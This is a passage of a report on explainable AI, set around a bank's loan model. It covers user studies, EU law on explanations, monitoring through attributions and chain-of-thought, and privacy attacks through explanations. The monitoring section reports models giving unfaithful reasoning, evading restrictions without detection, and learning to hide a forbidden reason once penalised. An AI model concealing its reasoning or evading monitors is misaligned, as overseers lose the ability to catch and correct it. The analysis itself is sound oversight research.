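Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested separately how accurate and how complete an explanation should be. They call an explanation sound if each part of it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. Their 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, each listened to up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender and received explanations on paper. The recommender picked artists based on the habits of similar listeners, then used 100 decision trees to pick songs.

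The researchers scored how well participants understood the recommender by subtracting their incorrect statements about it from their correct ones and converting the result to a 0–10 scale.

| Explanation | How it described the choice of songs | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence and an overview of the process | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
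| Medium on both | One simplified tree | 10 similar listeners and the system's confidence | Mostly low scores |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners | Some of the worst scores |
| Complete but unsound | A rule using one feature | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence and an overview of the process | Second-best average score, but the least trust |

Completeness seemed to help more than soundness, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to do best because they thought the fullest one would overload people. People who received the real trees, with or without the overview, tended to focus on those complicated sheets and had more questions. Participants with the one-feature rule sometimes noticed that it was implausible, and one could not understand why the system kept using loudness and ignoring everything else.

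Each group had only four or five people, so chance could account for much of this. The scoring also favoured the complete explanations, because it gave credit for describing the selection process, which only those two groups could read about on the overview sheet. Participants spent up to two hours on choosing songs, a low-stakes task, and few people would spend that long on a refusal letter.

A much larger study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), found that people who saw a model's internal weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight, and only some of them saw its weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its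 output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The researchers suggest that participants who saw the weights were worse at catching mistakes because the extra information overloaded them.

The displayed weights were the model itself, so they were perfectly faithful, and with two features they were also simple. Participants understood the model, but this did not help them catch its errors. A loan officer may know exactly how the bank's model weighs debt but fail to notice that someone typed an extra zero in an applicant's debt.

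Explanations written by language models present the opposite problem, because they are easy to read whether or not they are true. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts that pushed models towards wrong answers. In one version, the first option was the correct answer to every example question in the prompt. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks, but the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned them and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now very old, but the experiment is still a reason not to judge a written explanation by how well it reads.

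An explanation's length can also mislead people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. So a bank that wants applicants to accept its refusals has a reason to write long letters, even if they are uninformative.

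### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people information about the use of their data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" and in plain language. People must therefore be able both to obtain the information and to understand it. An introductory passage of the regulation also recommends visualisation where appropriate, which helps some readers, but blind readers need an alternative.

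In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how this duty applies to automated credit scoring. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had judged her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

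An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose its mathematical formula and the values it had assigned to her. The expert thought it should also disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check that the formula and values were accurate.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which in this report's terms means the explanation must be faithful. The judges added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The explanation therefore has to be both faithful and understandable.

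Under the judgment, the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the system used, and should also enable her to express her view and contest the decision. It does not have to be completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The statement about €6,000 of debt would be a good start for the bank's applicant, but it would not tell her that the model also used her postcode.

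The judges rejected the Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Publishing explanations can leak private data or help others copy a model, and this procedure protects companies from having to publish their formulas. But the person may have to rely on an official to check whether the explanation she received is true.

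### A short version with detail on request

Layered explanations can partly resolve the conflict. The bank's letter could begin with one sentence saying that the applicant's debts were the main obstacle and that she would have got the loan with debts of €6,000. A second layer could list every kind of data the model used and how each affected her score. The bank could keep a third layer, including the model itself, for the regulator.

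The short version can then be incomplete, because the longer ones supply the rest, but it must be consistent with them. The bank can leave the smaller numbers out of the first layer, but it cannot replace the real reasons with simpler ones that the second layer contradicts. Every layer should also be available in formats that blind applicants can use, because a short spoken summary is a poor substitute for the detail.

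Kulesza and colleagues suggested a form of layering in which people start with a concrete explanation of one song and can then open a more abstract account of the system. They did not test this, though their results give some reason to try it. Participants rarely consulted the overview sheet on how the recommender worked, but half of those who did later described correctly how it chose artists, a higher share than for any other sheet.

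*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2019) came closer to a test by comparing simple overall feedback with detailed feedback that updated as people used the system. Participants expected the detailed version to work better but changed their minds after trying it, apparently because the detail distracted them. The researchers concluded that people may benefit from simple feedback at first, partly because it hides possible errors and lets them form a working idea of the system. Hiding errors is a drawback for a loan officer, whose job includes finding them.

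Neither study compared a layered explanation with a short one and a long one for people facing a consequential decision. The bank could do this by sending each version to a random third of refused applicants and then asking them whether their postcode had counted against them. It should also record how many people open the second layer. Kulesza and colleagues cite work by Bunt and others which found that people with no control over a system had very little interest in any explanation of it. If most applicants read only the first sentence, they won't learn about a postcode effect that appears only in the second layer.

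## What does monitoring require of explanations?

Monitoring involves comparing thousands of explanations over months or years, whereas the refused applicant reads an explanation of a single decision. Software does most of the comparing, so the explanations can be long and technical, but they have to be comparable from one month to the next.

Researchers use explanations for monitoring in two main ways. They track attributions over time to catch changes that don't show in a model's outputs, and they read the written reasoning or internal activity of language models for signs of error or misconduct.

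### Tracking attributions over time

Ideally, the bank would monitor its model by checking whether its decisions were right. But it learns whether borrowers repay only years later, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. As Mougan Navarro (2025) explains in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, calculating accuracy without these outcomes is hard and often impossible. However, the bank has the applications, scores and attributions from the first day.

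Suppose it calculates each feature's contribution relative to a fixed reference applicant who scores 0.20. The averages for all applicants are:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Debts | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Job tenure | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average score | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The model is the same in both months, but between them the bank opened a branch near a university in an expensive district. Many of its new applicants are students with low incomes but a postcode that raises their scores. A chart of average scores would show no change, although postcode may be a poor guide to whether a student will repay.

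To catch the change, the bank could use a simple procedure:

1. It records January's average contributions as the baseline.
2. Each month, it adds up how far the contributions have moved from the baseline. In June, income has moved by 0.20 and postcode by 0.20, so the distance is 0.40.
3. It sets a threshold from experience. If the distance never exceeded 0.07 in a year when nothing important changed, 0.10 might be reasonable.
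4. June's 0.40 is above the threshold, so an alarm goes off and someone investigates.

The alarm shows that the scores now rest on different grounds. Whether they are worse scores is for the investigator to find out.

### When retraining sets off the alarm

Now suppose the bank retrains the model every month. Because income and postcode are correlated, the chance elements of training can move up to 0.10 of the contribution from one to the other, in either direction. The distance may then be misleading:

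| | Baseline: income, postcode | New month: income, postcode | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of applicants | 0.40, −0.05 | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Many new students | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.15 | 0 |

In the first row, retraining alone produces a distance as large as the real change did. In the second, the noise raises income's contribution from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers postcode's from 0.25 to 0.15, which completely hides the students' effect. A threshold of 0.10 would give the bank frequent false alarms, while one above 0.40 would prevent false alarms from noise but could miss the real change.

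The bank can separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. If it runs January's model on June's applicants, any difference from January comes from the applicants. If it runs June's model on January's applicants, any difference comes from retraining. The bank could also average the contributions over 25 retrained models, which would cut the typical error to a fifth if the errors were independent. But the average would describe all 25 models rather than the one the bank uses to decide who gets a loan.

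Making the explanations artificially steady would hide that the retrained model in the first row uses postcode more, which a regulator concerned about discrimination would want to know.

Monitoring needs a method that gives the same explanation when the model and the input stay the same. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, excluded LIME from their monitoring experiments because they could not have told whether a change in its explanations came from the data or from its random sampling.

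Monitoring also needs features that keep their meaning. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, monitored a model that classifies networks of bitcoin transactions. Renumbering the transactions moved one measure of change by 0.83, though the data were the same. Grouping links in the network by their structural role instead of by number reduced this false movement to zero. The bank would have a similar problem if the postal service renumbered its districts.

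### Explanation shift

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) define the title term as the statistical distance between a model's explanations on its training data and those on new data. They compare whole distributions, which can change even when the averages do not.

Mougan and colleagues' detector is a second model that classifies a person's attributions as coming from the old data or the new. Accuracy no better than chance indicates no shift. If the detector does better than chance, its own weights show which features' contributions have changed. In one test, they trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, then applied it to other parts of the United States in 2018. Puerto Rico showed the largest shift, and citizenship status contributed most to it.

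Because SHAP attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, any change in the distribution of predictions must also change the distribution of attributions. Attributions can also reveal changes that leave the distribution of predictions the same. Suppose a model adds two features, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the features swap ranges, its predictions have the same distribution as before, between 1 and 3, but the attributions for both features change.

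Attributions can also be more useful to monitor than the inputs. In another test, the model multiplied two features, and the researchers raised the correlation between them from 0 to 0.2. Checking each input separately detected no change (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60), while the attributions clearly differed. A check on all the inputs together could also have caught this, but such checks also raise an alarm when the only change is in a feature the model ignores. The attributions correctly stayed the same in that case.

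Mougan Navarro applies the same comparison to fairness. If a detector can tell two social groups apart by their attributions, the model is treating them differently. The bank could use this to find a hidden penalty for living in one district, because the attributions for that district would differ even if its refusal rate were the same as elsewhere.

Monitoring attributions cannot reveal concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. In a recession, for example, people with the same incomes and debts as before may default more often. If the applications and the model stay the same, so do the scores and the attributions, even though the decisions have become worse. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift and therefore cannot predict how much a model's performance will fall.

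### How early is the warning?

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the model starts making mistakes. An early alarm is possible when the model has a fallback. For example, the bank's model adds 0.16 to the score if an applicant has a high income or no debts. When an applicant has both, SHAP divides the credit between them. If income figures start to go missing, the credit shifts to the lack of debts, but the score stays the same. The score falls only if the debt figures fail too, so the bank has some time to repair the data.

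Szandala and Raczkowski tested this idea on artificial networks containing two patterns, either of which was enough for the right answer. They gradually damaged one pattern and then the other. The model's shortlist of answers was guaranteed to include the right one 90 percent of the time. Across four kinds of gradual change, with 30 runs each, an alarm based on the explanations went off a median of 8 to 14.5 batches before that guarantee failed, with 64 networks in each batch. When both patterns failed at once, there was no early warning.

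How early the alarms came also depended on the model. Of 30 models trained on data from the same source, 18 could still classify well after the researchers removed the first pattern. In one kind of gradual change, alarms came a median of 20.5 steps early for those 18 models and typically 3.5 steps too late for the other 12. Those 12 had no fallback to switch to, so even a perfect explanation could not have given early warning of a switch.

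The type of explanation also matters. Attributions gave early warnings, but a counterfactual score did not, because it changed at about the same time as the predictions. The refused applicant may prefer to hear that she would have got the loan if her debts had been €6,000, while the bank's monitoring team would do better with the attributions.

These results are weaker than they first appear. For one of the four kinds of change, the original measure warned too late, and the researchers added a second measure after seeing this. The original measure also gave no warning in all 30 runs in which growing background clutter broke the guarantee. On the bitcoin data, it detected artificial changes a median of 27 steps early with no false alarms, but no measure gave warning of a real event, the sudden closure of a darknet market. Tracking the structure of the artificial networks, without explanations,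 gave warnings at least as early. Attributions had the advantage of showing whether the model's reliance had changed.

Zafar and colleagues looked for cases in which attributions fail to reveal harm. They used data on American defendants and a model that predicts reoffending, then altered the age and race columns. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly flagged rose from 38 to 70 percent in the protected group and from 10 to 36 percent in the privileged group. SHAP's five most important features did not reveal the problem, because age was not among them before or after the change.

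This is partly a fault of the comparison, because a list of the top five features is a crude summary and the full distribution of attributions might have changed. In some of Zafar and colleagues' other tests, the list stayed the same because the model's performance had barely changed, leaving little to detect. Their system combines several checks, including a decision tree that imitates the model, and raises an alarm if any check fails. It raised an alarm in every test they reported, but they did not test enough harmless changes to show how often it would raise false alarms.

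Attributions can also help after an alarm. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in SHAP values to diagnose why supply-chain forecasts have become less accurate. Someone at the bank has to understand the attributions at that stage, even if only software has processed them until then.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

If the bank uses a language model, it can also monitor the reasoning the model writes before each decision. A second language model could read all of this reasoning and alert a loan officer when it finds a forbidden reason, such as the applicant's postcode. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes this kind of monitoring as a promising way to catch an intention to misbehave, but warns that it misses some misconduct and may not remain possible.

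The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and any other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors commonly read both the system's actions and its reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Monitorability requires less than complete faithfulness. To catch the model using postcode, the monitor needs the text to mention postcode whenever the model relies on it, but the text can leave out how the model weighed income against debts.

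In another way, monitoring requires more, because explanations must be faithful in the cases the monitor is meant to catch, not just on average. Suppose the model processes 10,000 applications and relies on postcode in 100 of them. If its reasoning omits postcode in those 100 cases but is accurate in the other 9,900, it is faithful 99 percent of the time, and the monitor still misses all 100.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) proposes three kinds of test. The first changes something in the task and checks whether the reasoning reveals the effect of that change. The second checks whether the reasoning shows the steps that a task requires, and the third checks whether it reveals a known property of the result, such as cheating. In practical settings, monitors that had access to the reasoning did better than monitors given only actions. The models tested were generally but not perfectly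 monitorable.

The reliability of such figures depends on the accuracy of the labels behind them. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open problem* argues that measurement remains unsolved partly because researchers often rely on rules of thumb to decide whether a model misbehaved. If they label an innocent action as cheating, a monitor that correctly ignores it appears to have failed. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) nevertheless argues for such measurements because they could show how much monitoring a powerful system needs.

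### What the reasoning has to contain

A model's written reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the model needs to write it to solve the problem. Most people need paper to multiply two long numbers, so their working shows how they got the answer. Someone who can multiply them in her head doesn't need to write down the steps, so any she does write may not show how she got the answer.

AISI has found that models can now do much more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A loan decision probably takes far less thought than a competition problem, so a model like this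 might not need to write out its reasons for refusing an applicant.

How much a model can do unseen depends partly on its architecture. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report the "opaque serial depth" of their most capable models, which is roughly the number of consecutive computation steps a model can carry out without producing anything readable. Under its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, companies would include models they use only internally, and outside evaluators would verify the reports.

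Monitoring also requires the model to write down the relevant information. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when researchers told them to, although they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the tests do not measure how often they omit content in ordinary use.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, but a refused applicant needs a short letter. A layered explanation can give the applicant that letter and keep the full reasoning for the monitor.

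In OpenAI's tests, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power overall, which costs money. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also helped. So did giving a weak monitor more time to think, especially if it could read the model's reasoning.

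Monitors that see only actions may be becoming less effective. In AISI's weakest simulated test environment, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to get past its restrictions succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of trials in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A newer, unnamed model had a rate of 32 percent.

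*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might become harder. Later that year, in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) suggested that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### When training improves the text and spoils the evidence

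The bank might not want its model to write that an applicant comes from a bad area, so it could penalise such remarks in training. The model could then stop using postcode, or keep using it without mentioning it. Either change would avoid the penalty, and the monitor's results would show the same improvement.

Suppose that before the penalty, the model relied on postcode in 100 cases and mentioned it in 90. Afterwards, it relies on postcode in 80 cases and mentions it in 10. The number of cases where it relies on postcode without mentioning it has risen from 10 to 70, even though the fall in the monitor's count from 90 to 10 looks like a great improvement.

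Written reasoning is useful evidence as long as nothing rewards the model for making it look good. Training the model to make its reasoning polite, reassuring or plausible might improve the explanation for customers but make it less useful for monitoring.

*Monitoring Monitorability* warns that some training procedures may destroy monitorability, but training that neither rewards nor penalises the text seems to do little damage. OpenAI examined training runs that rewarded two of its advanced models for results, and found no material loss of monitorability at the scale it was then using. That evidence is from 2025, and AISI's newer results are less reassuring.

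Checking and rewarding each step of a model's reasoning trains the reasoning text, but it might also make the model safer, so developers who leave the reasoning alone may miss that benefit. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) accepts that this training could be the right choice even if it makes monitoring harder. A developer who chose it would need another way to find out what the model was doing.

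One possibility is to translate the numbers the model computes internally into readable text. This does not require the model to write anything down.

This kind of translation is itself an explanation, so it can be unfaithful. If the bank's tool reports that the model is "thinking about the applicant's neighbourhood", the bank should check whether changing the postcode changes both the report and the score.

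### What an overseer can do with the warning

Monitoring is useful only if it leads to action. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs enough knowledge of the situation, the causal power to change the outcome, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit her role. Zhang and colleagues use these conditions in their own framework.

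Explanations mainly contribute to knowledge. After June's alarm, the loan officer knows that scores now depend less on income and more on postcode. She could have learned part of this from the applications themselves, but not how the model uses postcode.

Explanations can point to something she could change, such as the weight of postcode. But her causal power comes from the bank, which must give her the authority to suspend the model or send the students' applications to a colleague. A warning eight weeks before the model starts to fail may come too late if only a committee that meets every three months can suspend it.

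Tiredness, distraction or a habit of deferring to the machine can weaken self-control. A monitor that raises too many false alarms makes this worse, because an officer who has investigated 20 of them may dismiss the next alarm unread. Zafar and colleagues recognise this danger in their own system. Reducing false alarms therefore matters for the officer's self-control as well as her knowledge.

No explanation can give the officer fitting intentions. If the bank pays her for every loan she approves, she has a reason to ignore June's alarm even if she understands it perfectly and could suspend the model that afternoon.

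## How do security, privacy and safety affect explanations?

An explanation is useful because it reveals more about the model than the decision alone does. The same information can help a competitor copy a bank's model, or help someone find out whose records the bank used for training. Protecting against these uses can make explanations worse. The bank may also want to hide something from the people it explains its decisions to.

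### What a gradient gives away

Suppose the bank uses a linear model, which multiplies each of four features by a weight and adds a constant:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + c

The gradient of this model is the list (w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄) for every applicant. A competitor who obtains one gradient therefore has every weight, and can work out the constant from one score. With scores alone, the competitor would need five applications, because there are five unknowns. Decisions contain even less information than scores, since each is only a yes or a no, so the competitor would have to search for the points where refusals turn into loans.

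The advantage of gradients grows with the number of features. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) recovered a simple classifier of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as features, from a single query that returned a gradient. Without gradients, this takes 784 queries. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, about h log h gradient queries are enough to reproduce the function of a network with one hidden layer of h units, however many features it has. Without gradients, the number of queries also grows with the number of features.

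The proof uses the fact that such a network is linear except where one of its units switches on or off. The gradient jumps at those places, and the size of the jump reveals the unit's weights except for a sign, which further queries determine.

Milli and colleagues trained copies of more complex networks and measured the copies' accuracy. A copy of one digit classifier reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when only predictions were available. For two larger networks that classify colour photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over slightly altered inputs, gave almost no protection against copying.

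A counterfactual, such as the statement that the refused applicant would have got the loan with debts of €6,000, identifies a point on the other side of the line between refusal and approval. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Aïvodji and others used 1,000 queries for counterfactuals to build a copy of the model that agreed with the original on about 93 percent of census records. In newer work, Khouna and others recovered some decision trees exactly, using only counterfactuals.

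Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. LIME and SHAP helped attackers copy several simple models of tabular data, but pixel-by-pixel explanations did not give them enough useful information to copy the image classifiers tested.

### Training records and private letters

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone was in the data would reveal the diagnosis.

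Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) explain in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* why gradients can help reveal whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to push the line between two decisions away from the training records, so the model's score is often flatter around them than around new records. A small gradient is therefore a sign that the record may have been in the training data. In their experiments, half of the records came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

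The attack using gradients did better than guessing on shopping records with 600 features and hospital stays with 6,170, but not on census records or records of diabetic patients, which had far fewer features. The census model was 85 percent accurate on both training records and new ones, while the hospital-stay model's accuracy fell from 98 percent on training records to 52 percent on new ones, a sign that it had memorised much of its training data. But the attack did not always work on models that had memorised their data. It failed on an image classifier whose accuracy fell from 97 to 29 percent, because gradients vary so much from one image to another.

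SmoothGrad also defeated these attacks, although it had barely slowed model copying in Milli and colleagues' experiments. A defence can therefore protect the customers in the bank's training data without protecting the bank's model from being copied.

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and reported up to 74.9 percent more leakage than earlier work. This result needs some caution because they trained their attack to separate training images from images of a different kind, so it may partly have learned to recognise unfamiliar images. When they used the same kind of images for both groups, the attack identified at most 0.52 percent of training images while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the others.

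Oksuz and colleagues argue that an attacker who has an explanation should be compared with the same attacker without it. An attack may succeed because of better search methods or extra data. Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker who already knew the size of the model's error on each record gained nothing from the explanations. But Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment on recordings of brain activity in which counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent.

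The person who receives an explanation can also lose privacy, even if her record was never in the training data. Suppose the bank's linear model subtracts 0.02 for each €1,000 of debt and the average applicant owes €3,000. For a linear model, the SHAP value for debt is then

−0.02 × (debt in thousands − 3)

Anyone who knows these two figures and finds the refused applicant's letter, which lists −0.12 for debt, can calculate that she owes €9,000. Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact SHAP values allow this kind of reconstruction for linear regression. For more complicated models, the attacker has to estimate the private data, with varying success.

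### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a program releases. The program adds carefully measured random noise, so that its results would be almost as likely without that person. Formally, let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in one record. A randomised program A is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

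Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. An attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that someone's record is in the data can become at most 52.5 percent sure if ε is 0.1, and 73 percent sure if ε is 1. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97 percent, so the guarantee is weak.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is to limit each record's influence on every adjustment of the parameters, then add noise to the adjustment. Any explanation calculated only from the finished model and public information is then private to the same degree, so the bank can release as many as it likes without weakening the privacy guarantee for the training records. If the bank also uses customers' records to calculate SHAP values, those records need separate protection. Private training doesn't protect the debts in the applicant's letter or stop a competitor from copying the model.

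The bank can protect the data used for an explanation by adding noise to the explanation. Suppose it adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of the refused applicant's attributions. Her true attributions are −0.05 for job tenure and −0.02 for postcode, so the noise will make postcode appear to have counted against her more than job tenure about one time in three.

If she could request the letter 100 times with fresh noise, she could average the answers and reduce the noise to 0.005. Each answer therefore uses up part of a privacy budget, and ten answers at ε = 0.1 can use as much of it as one at ε = 1. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) uses less of the budget by reusing already released explanations. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that private explanations of the same decision will differ each time they are generated,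 which makes them hard to trust. The bank can avoid this by generating one letter and keeping it, but the applicant then has to rely on that letter, including any error in it.

### How much explanation quality suffers

Experimental results differ on how much privacy protection harms explanations. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* found that stronger privacy for the model made its explanations worse. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites work by Saifullah and others that found severe losses of fidelity across many kinds of model and data. But *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that three faithfulness scores stayed near their original level. The models became less accurate with private training, especially when the privacy was strong.

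Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers compare. A faithfulness score compares an explanation with the private model, and a method can describe a noisy model as faithfully as any other. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) instead compared explanations of private and ordinary models that gave the same prediction for a chest X-ray, and found them largely uncorrelated. This is a problem for a hospital that wants to use the private model's explanations in place of the ordinary model's. But the explanations may still describe the private model accurately, because the two models may reach the same diagnosis in different ways.

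The effect of noise on counterfactuals depends on where it is added. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) added noise to the program that generates them and measured how far the suggested changes moved the model towards the desired outcome. On housing data, this gain was 0.488 without noise and 0.055 at a high noise level. An applicant who followed such advice might pay off thousands of euros of debt with little effect on the model's output. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that privacy had only a limited effect on the quality of counterfactuals, but it measured quality by the size of the suggested changes and the number of features involved, which doesn't show whether the changes would lead to the desired outcome.

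In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) built explanations from conditions inside the model's own decision trees. With strong privacy, attackers could do no better than guess who was in the training data. When the model contained many trees, the explanations also stayed consistent with those of a version without privacy. However, the private trees use random features and thresholds to avoid revealing anything about the data, so a condition such as "debts above €8,000" may be a true part of the model but have an arbitrary threshold.

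### Defences and their costs

Oksuz and colleagues found no defence that works against every attack, because each one protects a particular thing.

| Defence | Protects | Leaves exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Training records | The applicant's details, the model | Lower accuracy; disputed effect on explanations |
| Limiting, removing or blurring attribution values | Training records, without a guarantee | The model and the applicant's details, unless tested | At most 3.3% average loss of stability in Ben Hmida and colleagues' tests |
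| Private counterfactuals | The model | Copies made from predictions alone | Less useful advice |
| Limits on the number of requests | The model | Attackers with several accounts or efficient methods | Slower work for honest auditors |
| Access controls and early deletion | Letters to applicants | Letters that applicants share | Fewer records for later complaints |

The second defence seems to offer the best trade-off. Ben Hmida and colleagues found that it reduced leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent with only a small loss in explanation robustness. They measured robustness because their faithfulness scores varied too widely between methods. But even a blank picture gets a perfect robustness score, so the small loss does not show that the explanations stayed faithful. Before using this defence, the bank would have to check that the altered attributions still predict how the score responds to changes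 in debt.

The defences also have to cover everything the bank releases. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, a defence hid signs of membership in the model's predictions but not in its explanations, and attackers who used the explanations were still very successful.

### When the explainer gains from a bad explanation

A developer who uses attributions to debug her own model has no reason to mislead herself. The bank and the refused applicant are in a different position, because she wants grounds for a complaint and the bank would rather not provide any. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, the 2022 paper by Bordt and others, argues that most situations in which the law requires an explanation are like this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

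1. The provider and the recipient have opposed interests.
2. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings and the data it uses for comparison.
3. Different choices give different explanations of the same decision, and usually none is the single correct one.
4. The provider can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and the recipient cannot show that the choice was wrong.

The applicant's attributions show how this can happen even when every number is correct. The bank compared her with the average applicant, who scores 0.66, and postcode received −0.02. It could instead compare her with the average applicant from her own district, who scores 0.62. Her shortfall of 0.10 might consist of −0.11 for debt, −0.03 for job tenure and +0.04 for income. Postcode would receive exactly 0, because everyone in the comparison has the same one. This comparison is a natural one, but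 the explanation would no longer show any disadvantage from living in the district.

Providers can also go further than choosing. As Günther and colleagues note, researchers have shown in experiments that a dishonest provider can falsify explanations.

Bordt and others conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving their legal purpose, and that other mechanisms would often work better. This is convincing for attributions when the bank chooses the method, but less so for counterfactuals that the bank has to honour. If the bank writes in its letter that the applicant would get the loan with debts of €6,000, she can pay off €3,000 and apply again, and a refusal would then prove the letter wrong. This commitment prevents the bank from giving false advice, but the bank can still choose which true advice to give.

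A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance. She could also limit the model's complexity, for example with the curvature bound that makes a gradient informative, but someone other than the bank would have to check that the model stays within the limit.

### How much data an auditor needs

An auditor might find contradictions by comparing many applicants' decisions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) that such an audit can require an enormous amount of data, especially when the model has many features.

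A local explanation is hard to test because it applies only to people similar to the applicant, so the auditor needs other people in the same small region of the data. Suppose the region covers a tenth of the range of each feature, and applicants are spread evenly and independently across those ranges. With four features, the auditor needs about 10,000 applicants to find one inside the region. With ten features, she needs about 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. Real applicants cluster together, so she would need fewer, but the number still rises quickly as the region gets smaller.

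Pooling everyone's explanations lets the auditor test many of them with the same data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg allow for this in their proof, but the auditor can still need a prohibitive number of data points. They conclude that when the data have many dimensions, giving each person a decision and an explanation may not be enough, because nobody can rule out that the explanations are made up.

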